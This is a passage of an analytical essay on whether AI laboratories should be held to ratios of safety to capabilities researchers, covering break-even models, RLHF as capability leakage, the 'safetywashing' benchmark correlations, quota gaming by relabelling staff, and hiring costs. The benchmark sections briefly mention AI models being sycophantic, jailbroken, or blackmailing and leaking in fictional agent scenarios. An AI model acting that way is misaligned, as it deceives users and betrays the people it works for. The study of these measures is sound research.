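Researchers also differ in how much they produce. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If ten of the 1,000 safety researchers are each worth 100 ordinary ones, the group does the work of 1,990 ordinary researchers. Another 500 ordinary recruits would then increase its headcount by 50 percent but its output by only 25 percent. Adding 500 ordinary capabilities researchers would also have less effect if talent were equally uneven among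 them. But if a laboratory fills its safety quota with whoever is available while competing hard for the best capabilities researchers, its ratio of safety to capabilities researchers could rise even as safety's share of the useful work falls.

The assumption of constant output is also doubtful for capabilities research, because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and share limited compute. Suppose that 10 percent more capabilities researchers produce only 3 percent more progress. Adding 500 of them would then bring the threshold forward by about eight weeks, from ten years to 9.85. This makes hiring on both sides safer but dismissals less useful, since removing 3,333 capabilities researchers would delay the threshold to only 11.3 years instead of 15.

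Under that assumption, the ratio no longer determines the amount of safety work. If safety researchers don't get in each other's way, hiring 500 of them still yields 15,000 researcher-years, while removing the 3,333 capabilities researchers yields only about 11,300, even though both laboratories would report a ratio of 1:6.7. The two approaches would again produce the same amount of safety progress only if crowding were equally bad among safety and capabilities researchers, and the gain would then be about 13 percent instead of 50.

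### Work that needs calendar time

Some safety researchers reject the break-even rule because they think calendar time is scarcer than researcher-years. They distinguish between work that many people can do at the same time and work in which each step depends on the one before. Thousands of people can test how a model behaves in thousands of situations. Adding people is a harder way to speed up the search for the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals, because researchers have to understand why the old concepts fail before they can invent better ones.

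Suppose safety requires 25 years of work that must be done step by step, and AGI is 26 years away. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves too little time for that work, so it ruins the chance of success even if it also completes 900 researcher-years of safety work that could be done in parallel. Such a project could still have an excellent ratio of safety to capabilities work.

The same thing can happen in the worked example. If one essential line of safety research takes nine years and nine months however many people work on it, the original staff finish it three months before the threshold. If employers add 500 people to each side, the threshold comes after nine and a half years and the research isn't ready, although safety researchers have done 43 percent more work in total. If the research takes 12 years instead, adding 500 safety researchers doesn't get it finished before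 the threshold, but removing 3,333 capabilities researchers, which produces the same ratio, delays the threshold long enough.

In a comment to Gooen and Shovelain, jessicat wrote that nobody has worked on reducing safety to an ordinary AI problem for long enough to rule out that 20 very able mathematician-philosophers could do it in 20 years. That is 400 researcher-years, which 1,000 safety researchers would complete in less than five months. But if the work takes 20 years however many people do it, hiring another 980 will not produce an answer before the threshold in year ten. When jessicat pointed out that the model leaves this out, Gooen answered that it measures the significance of research, not the effort put into it. That is a fair defence of the model, but a hiring ratio counts people, so anyone who uses the model to justify a ratio has to explain how effort turns into significance.

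Supporters of moving faster reply that as AGI gets closer, more talented people will take up safety, employers will pay them more, and researchers will have a real system to study instead of speculating. The last few years before AGI could then contain more researcher-years of safety work than all the years before them, but they would still be only a few calendar years. If a field has to discard its basic ideas three times before it understands the problem, and each time needs new people who weren't trained in the old ideas, more money in those last years won't make all three changes happen in time.

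The importance of this objection depends on how much of the remaining safety work has to be done step by step, which nobody has measured. People who think most of it does tend to cite theoretical work, such as general relativity or the rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where one person spent years rethinking a subject. But safety research on present-day models often consists of experiments, and more people can usually run more tests. AI could also shorten the steps, since a system that reasons quickly could go through several rounds of thinking in the time a person needs for one. The objection is therefore strong against relying on a ratio for theoretical work, but weaker for testing and evaluation.

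### Small teams with large computers

A high ratio could also fail to help. If there were 10,000 safety researchers and 100 capabilities researchers, the ratio would be 100:1. The 100 might still build something that kills everyone before the 10,000 had worked out how to prevent it, since building a dangerous system may be much easier than building a safe one.

In the worked example this couldn't happen soon, because 100 people would need 1,000 years to do 100,000 researcher-years of work. The objection is really to the assumption that capability requires a fixed amount of labour. More compute also brings more capability, so a small team with enough chips might not need many researcher-years. A field-wide ratio would then be a poor measure of the danger, which would depend more on how many chips the team had and whether it applied what the 10,000 safety researchers had learned.

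Safety researchers might also conclude only that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If so, hiring more of them would produce more warnings without bringing the world closer to the safety threshold, and capabilities researchers might carry on as before. Larsen and colleagues would still count a convincing warning as a success, because it could persuade laboratories to slow down. The benefit would then come from delaying AGI rather than from adding to safety knowledge, so a model that adds up safety research would not include it.

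### If the ratio changes near the threshold

The break-even rule uses the world's future ratio, and there are reasons to expect that ratio to change. A frightening incident could persuade governments and laboratories to move thousands of people into safety. Anyone who thinks the result will be close, and that the world will take safety much more seriously towards the end, should be more reluctant to advance capabilities now.

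Suppose a new law takes effect after eight years and increases the number of safety researchers from the original 1,000 to 5,000. The ratio rises from 1:10 to 1:2, and safety researchers do 18,000 researcher-years of work by the threshold in year ten. Now suppose a laboratory hires 100 safety and 400 capabilities researchers at the start. Its hiring ratio is 1:4, much higher than the world's 1:10 at that time.

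The hires add about 960 researcher-years of safety work but bring the threshold forward by nearly five months. Without the law, losing those months would remove only about 380 researcher-years of safety work, so the hires would do good on balance. With the law, the loss is about 1,920 researcher-years, because 5,000 people would have been doing safety work during those months. The hires therefore leave the world with about 960 fewer researcher-years of safety work than if the laboratory had hired nobody.

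This result depends on the law having a fixed date. If governments instead act when capability reaches 80 percent of the dangerous level, faster progress makes them act sooner, and the hires add about 270 researcher-years on balance. To know whether 1:4 is good enough, a laboratory would have to predict both what will trigger the world's change in attitude and how large that change will be.

The ratio could also get worse near the threshold as AI systems do more of the research. Capabilities research may be easier to automate than safety research, because it is easier to tell whether a model scored higher than whether it became more trustworthy. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, as Rai reported, so a shift toward automated research doesn't seem distant.

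Google DeepMind has taken a more hopeful view. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, a series of short forum posts, rohinmshah says that the company's paper on its approach to safety mostly just points out that AI-driven safety work could match a large acceleration from AI-driven capabilities work. That could happen if a laboratory gave its safety teams enough AI assistants and could check their work. Otherwise, the last years before the threshold would add little to safety relative to capabilities, and the world would depend more on what safety researchers had finished earlier. That would be a reason to hire them sooner, whatever the final ratio.

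### A price instead of a ratio

Even when the break-even rule correctly identifies whether a project helps, it is a bad way to choose between projects. A project that produces one unit of safety research and no capabilities research has an infinite ratio, but most people would prefer one that produces ten units of safety research and one of capabilities research, a ratio of only 10:1.

Some safety researchers therefore favour a different measure, which is safety progress minus a price for acceleration:

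a − X × b.

Here X is the amount of safety research that must accompany a unit of capabilities research to make the combination worthwhile. The project with ten units of safety research is better than the project with one if X is below 9. In the threshold model with constant output, X equals R, the world's own ratio. Anyone who thinks safety needs calendar time, or expects the world to become more careful, will set X higher than today's ratio. Someone who thinks crowding and scarce compute limit what extra capabilities researchers can do will set it lower.

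A laboratory might have to choose between hiring 50 safety and 200 capabilities researchers and hiring 10 safety researchers and nobody else. A rule based only on the ratio favours the second option. If X is 0.1 and everyone is equally productive, the large group is worth 50 − 20 = 30 units a year and the small group only 10. If X is above 0.2, the small group is better, and above 0.25 the large group does more harm than good. A hiring ratio of 1:4 therefore breaks even when X is 0.25, and a laboratory that adopts it for new hires is in effect claiming that X is no higher than that.

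A rule based on X is harder to enforce than a ratio, because an auditor can count researchers but can't look up X. It is also easy to abuse, because much of the expected benefit of safety research lies in the future and people can defend almost any estimate of it. They usually want to conclude that their own work does good. A laboratory that already wants to hire the 200 capabilities researchers, for example, has an incentive to believe that X is below 0.25.

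## Safety research that also advances capabilities

The comparison between hiring 250 people and hiring ten assumed that safety researchers add nothing to capabilities. Suppose instead that each of the 50 safety researchers in the larger group also contributes half as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. The group then produces 225 units of capabilities progress a year instead of 200, and it breaks even at X = 0.22 instead of 0.25. An auditor who counts staff by job title will still report a ratio of 1:4.

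### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known example of such leakage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that safety researchers helped develop and nearly every chatbot company later used. People compare a language model's answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer, so nobody has to write down exactly what makes an answer good. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then gradually adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

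Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as alignment research. He thought researchers should build the simple solution first, see where it failed, and then move on to harder methods, such as having AI systems help people judge answers they can't check alone. A staff count in those years would have included him among the safety researchers. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

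Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). A critic in the comments argued that RLHF was almost the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3, the older model that few people outside the industry used. The critic said companies couldn't sell chatbots until RLHF gave them enough control to stop the chatbots from saying embarrassing things. Christiano thought the public was mostly reacting to a free and convenient chat window, and to several years of progress it hadn't noticed. He expected OpenAI could have got much the same result by training the model to imitate good conversations. The critic replied that good example conversations would have been much harder to produce.

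Two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT allow a nearly direct comparison between RLHF and imitation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model. Christiano had seen tests in which the newer model was only modestly better. One reader who had tried the older model in small Turing tests found it unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was far better. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models.

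The critic also pointed to Sydney, the Bing chatbot that became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, its behaviour would suggest that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. But this evidence from products is suggestive at best, because another reader noticed that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which points to poor training data.

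The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggests. The critic estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano objected at first, but was willing to accept the figure once it was clear that the critic was comparing it with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. The critic guessed eight to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly into building AGI. With the 1,000 safety researchers of the earlier worked example, four lost weeks amount to about 77 researcher-years of safety work, and 16 weeks to about 308. RLHF is responsible for only part of either loss, and whatever safety researchers learned from having the method early should be subtracted from that part, but nobody in the discussion measured it.

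Christiano also argued in his defence that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it became profitable. This is plausible, since companies were already using people's choices to improve search and translation. The critic was not persuaded, because the only other laboratory with its own RLHF programme was Anthropic, which employed some of the same people, and because John Schulman, whose team Christiano credited with building ChatGPT, also cared about safety. The critic wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no such connections.

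One reader pointed out that if others would have done the work anyway, as this defence claims, Christiano's contribution to safety was also close to nothing. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner. That is a good answer, but it applies to the harms as well. If the method came two years early, that gave companies more time to sell it as well as giving safety researchers more time to study it.

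### Models A, B and C

RLHF might look less ambiguous if its developers had measured its effect on capabilities from the start. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that safety researchers routinely measure how their work affects capabilities. They compare three models, illustrated here with invented scores. Model A scores 60 on a safety test and 70 on a general capability test. One researcher turns model A into model B, which scores 70 on both tests. Another turns model A into model C, which scores 70 for safety and 80 for capability.

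On safety scores alone, the two researchers did equally well. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard only model B as a clear improvement, because a more capable system can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. They call model C's extra capability a "capabilities externality". If ordinary models gain one safety point for every capability point, a laboratory could have matched model C's scores without any safety researchers by training a bigger model.

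In Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, researchers measure how much a method improves both a safety score and scores that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. The method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capability, though more cautious researchers can look for methods that barely affect capability. An example is anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model has seen before. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it much more than a model's accuracy would predict.

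They doubted that learning users' preferences would pass, because users prefer smarter models. They had similar doubts about making models truthful, a goal that combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty. Accuracy is a capability, so they recommended working on calibration and honesty. Capabilities research can also improve safety. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general data before any specialised training, made models more capable and improved several measures of safety.

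An obvious objection is that some dangers appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers have to build such systems to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that safety researchers already had plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that the rest of the field would build the more capable systems. It has, but that doesn't help researchers outside a laboratory that keeps its strongest models to itself, unless they go to work there.

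A more serious weakness is that the test measures only the model and misses a method's commercial effects. The critic argues that RLHF sped up AI by attracting customers and investors. A method could do that without changing accuracy on an image or reasoning test, so it would look like model B in the laboratory and still bring AGI closer.

### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a larger group that applied the same idea to the field's standard safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, the group (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) asked whether models score better on these benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They define safetywashing as presenting capabilities progress as safety progress.

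They first calculated a capabilities score for each model. They collected results on 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark's results to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models. Each model's value on it is its capabilities score, and the scores ranged from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

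Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100 percent when the rankings are identical, zero when they are unrelated and −100 percent when they are reversed. They expressed every safety score so that higher meant safer. They treated correlations under 40 percent as low; for comparison, their capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

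| Benchmark or measure | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Confidence fits the answers, mixed with accuracy | 95.5% |
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Copes with deliberately difficult text | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
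| MT-Bench | Gives preferred answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (used in research on supervising AI) | 77.7% |
| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos and misleading wording | 65.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 62.1% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Copes with stronger changes to wording | 45.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
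| RMS calibration error | Confidence fits the answers, accuracy aside | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks written by another AI | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
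| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemical | Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cyber | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biological | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested closely tracked general capability. Scores on these benchmarks had similar correlations with training compute, at 81.6 percent for ETHICS and 91.6 percent for QuALITY, so a company could raise them by buying more chips. Safety scores for sycophancy and weapons knowledge got worse as models became more capable, so a company couldn't raise those the same way.

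A benchmark's research area was a poor predictor of how its scores correlated with capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both belong to machine ethics, but ETHICS scores rise with capability while MACHIAVELLI scores fall. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures whether a model knows what is right and MACHIAVELLI measures what it tends to do, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. Even two ways of scoring calibration on the same questions had different correlations with capability, at 95.5 and 20.1 percent.

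These correlations are calculated across different models, so they don't measure what a particular safety researcher achieved. The Brier score is a fair way to compare two calibration methods on one model, because the model's accuracy stays roughly fixed. It is misleading when a company uses it to compare an old model with a bigger new one. Ren and colleagues accept this but think researchers soon forget such rules of use. For example, Google DeepMind reported a version of BBQ as a safety result, although BBQ's creators had included that version only to check question answering, and its correlation with capability was 76.8 percent.

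### Newer models and agents

Those figures come from models that are now several generations old, but the pattern has mostly held. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. The benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capabilities benchmarks than to one another, though the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

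BBQ again shows how this happens. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy had an average correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

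Desai and colleagues found that refusal is a clear exception. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency simply reflects capability. They also found that benchmarks produce similar results partly because of how researchers score them. Two tests graded by a language model tend to rank models similarly even when the tests cover different subjects. Some of the correlation between safety and capability may therefore come from the format of the tests.

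The link between safety scores and capability is weaker for agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two knowledge tests into a measure of capability. One of the tests, GPQA, had appeared as a safety benchmark in *Safetywashing*. The measure correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added newer models, the two safety correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, but the estimates were so uncertain that the change could be due to chance.

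*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also describes capability and safety as only partly correlated. It reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability more than general improvement in the models would predict. This strengthens the case that hiring ratios matter, because if every safety score rose with capability, additional safety staff would be working on problems that bigger models were about to solve.

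### Can a small field speed up a large one?

Even if much safety research also advances capabilities, its total effect may be small. Christiano argued that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, that they aren't trying to speed it up, and that extra effort on capabilities has diminishing returns. He noted that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from language researchers at Google who weren't working on alignment, and that the training method behind the GPT models had nothing to do with alignment either.

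Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and each safety researcher contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. Together, the safety researchers speed up capabilities by 1 percent, which brings a threshold ten years away forward by about five weeks. Under the break-even rule, one more safety researcher would do net harm only if she contributed more to capabilities than ten capabilities researchers combined.

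The argument gets weaker as the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers rises. At 1:2, if each safety researcher contributed half as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher, safety researchers would speed up capabilities work by 25 percent. So a hiring policy that succeeded in raising the ratio would remove the main reason for not worrying about leakage.

It also depends on averages, and RLHF may have been far from average. Christiano later made what he described as a wild guess that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years. If 10,000 people were working on capabilities, the average contribution would have been a hundredth of a percent, so his guess implies he contributed 20 or 30 times the average. His guess covers work on early language models as well as RLHF, and he thought safety-minded people did more harm by helping to train those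 models than by developing RLHF. A staff count may not separate the two kinds of work, because the same person may have done both under one title.

Settling this would require tracing where the methods in today's training came from. Christiano's argument holds if safety teams make up a tenth of research staff and originated a tenth or less of the important capabilities methods, but fails if they originated a third. Laboratories could also train the same model with and without a method and compare what customers will pay for each, which would detect the commercial effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika's test leaves out. The hardest question is how soon someone else would have found the method. If a team with no links to safety research independently found it within a year or so, that would be strong evidence that safety researchers had not sped up its discovery by much.

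### Meeting a quota by relabelling staff

A laboratory that has to meet a ratio could exploit this ambiguity. If a regulator required a headcount ratio of 1:4 from the hypothetical laboratory with 50 safety and 1,000 capabilities researchers, its managers could either hire 200 more safety researchers or relabel 160 capabilities researchers, which would give 210 and 840. For a ratio of 1:10, they would need to relabel 46.

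A laboratory under a hiring quota could easily find existing staff to count as safety researchers. Researchers have used the word "safety" for training models on users' preferences, reducing factual errors and making models cope with odd inputs. This work is also among the most useful to customers, so the laboratory would lose nothing by keeping people on it. Ren and colleagues observe that people tend to accept research as safety research when a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes it. They also think companies are especially prone to safetywashing, or presenting capabilities work as safety work, when regulators are watching, as they would be under a quota.

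A regulator could publish a list of topics that count as safety research. Compliance would be easy to check, and the list would stop a laboratory from counting chip design as safety. But it would put ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI under the same heading. It would also go out of date, because scale solves some safety problems and creates others.

Alternatively, an auditor could count work as safety research only if a company that cared solely about revenue would not pay for it. This test would exclude most preference training, since customers want its results, but it would also exclude a good deal of useful safety work. For example, a company that wants to sell agents to banks has commercial reasons to stop them from obeying malicious instructions, but doing so also makes the agents safer.

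Hendrycks and Mazeika's test relies less on anyone's intentions. An auditor could require evidence of how each safety project affects safety and capabilities scores, using the same starting model. This would expose a project that only makes the model smarter. The test would miss research with no agreed benchmark, which is why Ren and colleagues left out transparency (understanding what happens inside a model) and hidden backdoors. If only benchmarked projects counted, managers would have a reason to move staff away from those subjects.

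Benchmarks are also easy to game. In one studied by Wang and colleagues, models judge whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690 on the main measure, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested. Another benchmark counts an agent as safe if it tries to do something harmful and fails, so incompetence can raise the score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent reduce safety to passing or failing, ignoring how severe a failure would be. A project could therefore pass an audit by fixing many trivial faults while leaving a catastrophic one.

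The most direct defence against relabelling is to compare people's work before and after their titles changed. An auditor with access to project plans, code and compute records could see that the 160 renamed researchers were still running the same experiments. This comparison is harder for new recruits, who have no earlier work at the laboratory. The laboratory can advertise a departing capabilities engineer's job as a safety post, and if it keeps doing this, normal turnover will relabel the team within a few years without any employee's title changing. Outside researchers could review a sample of projects with the names and team titles removed, which would reduce the influence of the prestige that Ren and colleagues describe, but a company may refuse to show them its most valuable work.

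Counting full-time equivalents would also make relabelling less rewarding. If auditors counted a quarter of the 160 people's work as safety and the rest as capabilities, the laboratory would have the equivalent of 90 safety and 960 capabilities researchers, a ratio of about 1:11 instead of the 1:4 it claims. The laboratory would probably argue for counting half of their work as safety, which would make the ratio about 1:7.

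## What a hiring ratio would cost

The hypothetical laboratory could reach a headcount ratio of 1:4 at almost no cost by relabelling 160 capabilities researchers as safety staff. The honest way is to hire 200 new safety researchers, which means paying them, giving them computing power and finding experienced people to supervise them. The laboratory may also have to pay more to everyone who already does the same job.

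### What one added researcher costs

Salaries are the easiest part of the cost to find, because laboratories publish them in job advertisements. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* lists a base salary of $295,000 to $500,000 a year for designing experiments on whether models follow human intent. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists $350,000 to $500,000. Neither company seems to get safety researchers cheaply. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed*, which draws on the forms that American employers file when they hire foreign workers, puts base salaries for OpenAI's research scientists of all kinds at $245,000 to $685,000. The advertised alignment salaries fall well inside that range.

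Shares are worth much more than salaries. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees receive stock worth about $1.5 million each on average, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary show that it employed 110 people on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. That total consisted of £87.4 million in wages, £167.8 million in shares and about £2.8 million in pensions and other benefits, according to *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság.

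These averages could be too high or too low for a safety researcher. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) points out that the largest packages go to the people who develop the most advanced models, while the London office also employs sales and marketing staff, who presumably earn less.

Shares also aren't cash. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) explains that the British figure is the value the company booked as a cost, and that until OpenAI goes public, its staff can in practice sell their shares only at special sales to investors. OpenAI's other owners bear the cost, because their stake shrinks a little with each new share. A charity matching the package would have to pay in cash, but perhaps less of it. If an employee valued her shares at half their stated price because she couldn't freely sell them, $0.4 million in salary and $1.5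 million in shares would be worth $1.15 million to her.

Compute can cost as much as the researcher. Someone who keeps 64 chips busy all year uses about $1.1 million of compute, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. If the hypothetical laboratory spent $10 billion a year on compute and gave safety the 5 percent in Gan's baseline, its 50 safety researchers would have an average of $10 million each. A new recruit may not need that much, since a few large experiments can serve a whole team.

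Each recruit also takes time from a senior researcher, and senior researchers are scarce. If a supervisor who costs $2 million a year spends a tenth of her time on each recruit, that adds $200,000 a year per recruit. The cost of training also has to include the people who don't end up in safety jobs. Suppose a programme spends $50,000 per participant, and one participant in four takes up safety work that she would not otherwise have done. Training then costs $200,000 for each added researcher.

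The table puts these items together for a laboratory that pays like OpenAI.

| Item | First-year cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $0.4 million | Middle of the range OpenAI advertises |
| Shares | $1.5 million | Average for all OpenAI employees |
| Compute | $1.1 million | 64 chips at an assumed price |
| Supervision | $0.2 million | Assumed |
| Training | $0.2 million | Assumed, and paid only once |
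| Total | $3.4 million | |

Salary is about an eighth of the total. A nonprofit that paid $200,000, gave no shares, rented a tenth as many chips and had cheaper supervisors would spend much less on a researcher, a little over half a million dollars in the first year. These figures are also assumptions, but they suggest why someone with a fixed budget might prefer to fund posts outside the laboratories, if good researchers will take them.

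### Why headcount times salary falls short

The simplest estimate of a hiring ratio's cost, the number of recruits multiplied by what researchers earn today, can be far too low if pay rises. According to Infobae, the average package at OpenAI's British office was about $1.47 million in 2024, when the office had 55 people. The staff doubled to 110 in 2025, which would have cost $162 million at the 2024 average. The actual cost was about $345 million, because the average package also more than doubled, to $3.1 million.

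Most of that increase came from the rising value of OpenAI's shares and Meta's attempts to hire OpenAI's researchers, rather than from the office's own hiring. But a rule that made every laboratory hire more safety researchers at once would create similar competition for researchers. One employer can often find 50 more people at the going rate, but ten employers who each want 50 may have to bid against one another.

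Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the number of available researchers when pay rises by one percent. Employers who want 10 percent more researchers have to raise pay by 10 percent if the elasticity is 1, but by only 2 percent if it is 5.

Suppose 1,000 safety researchers each earn $0.5 million, employers want 500 more, and the elasticity is 1. Pay has to rise by 50 percent, to $0.75 million. If everyone gets the new rate, the total pay bill goes from $500 million to $1,125 million. The extra $625 million works out to $1.25 million per additional researcher, two and a half times the original salary. Of that, $0.75 million goes to the recruit and $0.5 million to raises for existing researchers.

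In general, the cost of each added researcher is

w × (1 + (1 + g) / e),

where w is the original pay, g is the size of the expansion as a fraction of the original staff, and e is the elasticity. The table applies this to the same expansion from 1,000 to 1,500 researchers.

| Supply elasticity | New pay for everyone | Extra pay bill | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1 million | $1,000 million | $2 million |
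| 1 | $0.75 million | $625 million | $1.25 million |
| 2 | $0.63 million | $438 million | $0.88 million |
| 5 | $0.55 million | $325 million | $0.65 million |
| Unlimited supply | $0.5 million | $250 million | $0.5 million |

An employer could save money by paying only the recruits at the higher rate. With an elasticity of 1, the 500 recruits would then cost $0.75 million each. But the original 1,000 would soon learn what their new colleagues earn, and some could get the higher rate by moving to another employer. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2025. NDTV Profit reports that Meta's offers drew away more than 20 employees, and that OpenAI then gave some of its research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, a few worth millions. Separate pay scales probably work best when the new jobs clearly differ from the old ones, such as one-year fellowships at another institution.

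The right elasticity depends on whom employers can recruit. If capabilities researchers can easily move into safety, the relevant labour market includes both groups. With 1,000 safety and 10,000 capabilities researchers, 500 extra safety posts raise total demand by only 4.5 percent. Even if the elasticity for the whole market is 1, pay rises only to about $0.52 million, and each added safety researcher raises the total pay of safety researchers by about $0.57 million. Employers of the 10,000 capabilities researchers also pay about $230 million more a year if they keep the same number of staff. Supporters of a ratio might not mind that, since it makes capabilities research more expensive.

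Over a few months, higher pay mostly moves existing researchers between employers, but over several years it can persuade physicists to retrain and students to choose the subject. Supply also depends on seniority. Training programmes turn away most applicants, but experienced researchers who can direct a project are hard to find at almost any salary. A ratio that counts juniors and seniors equally would push laboratories towards hiring juniors, whose supply probably responds more to pay.

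Raises are a smaller loss to society than to the employer. When existing safety researchers get $250 million more for the same work, the money moves from employer to employee without using up any labour or chips. Society's loss is whatever the 500 recruits would otherwise have produced, and society could be better off without that work if it would have advanced dangerous capabilities. A charity with a fixed budget still has to treat the raises as a cost, because it could have spent the $250 million on more people.

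### What happened with research subsidies

Governments have tried for decades to buy more research, and some of the money has gone into higher wages. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American survey data to compare scientists' pay with federal research spending. He found that more federal spending raised pay considerably, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defence. Most research money pays salaries, and the number of qualified scientists changes slowly. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research a subsidy produces could be 30 to 50 percent too high.

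On those figures, a programme that officials expected to produce 100 units of extra research would produce between 67 and 77. That is a smaller shortfall than in the example with an elasticity of 1, where $625 million added only 500 researchers instead of the 1,250 it would have paid for at the old salary. For a 50 percent expansion to lose as little as Goolsbee's figures imply, the elasticity would have to be between 3 and 5, and each added researcher would cost $0.65 million to $0.75 million. The comparison is rough, because some of a research budget goes to equipment rather than wages.

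Later evidence is more encouraging for subsidies. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013) found that a Dutch tax credit for companies' research wages raised researchers' pay only modestly. A broad credit covering every industry might have little effect on pay because each company can hire from a large workforce. Advanced AI safety is a much smaller field, more like the narrow defence specialties in which Goolsbee found large effects.

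AI also differs from both cases in how much companies already spend to hire the same people. Goolsbee argued that federal spending raised wages even at companies that got no subsidy, so they could afford less research. In AI, a big safety programme would raise the pay of capabilities researchers too. In principle laboratories would then hire fewer of them, but in practice they don't seem very sensitive to price. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's stock awards could reach 46 percent of its revenue in 2025, compared with about 6 percent at technology companies in the year before they went public. A company willing to pay that much probably wouldn't stop hiring capabilities researchers because they had become 5 percent more expensive, though universities and nonprofits might have to.

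Romer (2000) drew a different lesson in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*. He thought American policy had focused on increasing companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them, and he proposed paying for more graduate training instead. A hiring ratio has the same weakness, because it raises demand for safety researchers without increasing the supply. Under the earlier assumptions, $625 million spent on training at $200,000 per added researcher would prepare 3,125 people. They would still need employers to pay their salaries, and most would be juniors, so training can't replace hiring. But it would make sense to start training them a few years before a ratio takes effect.

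### Proposals to buy talent directly

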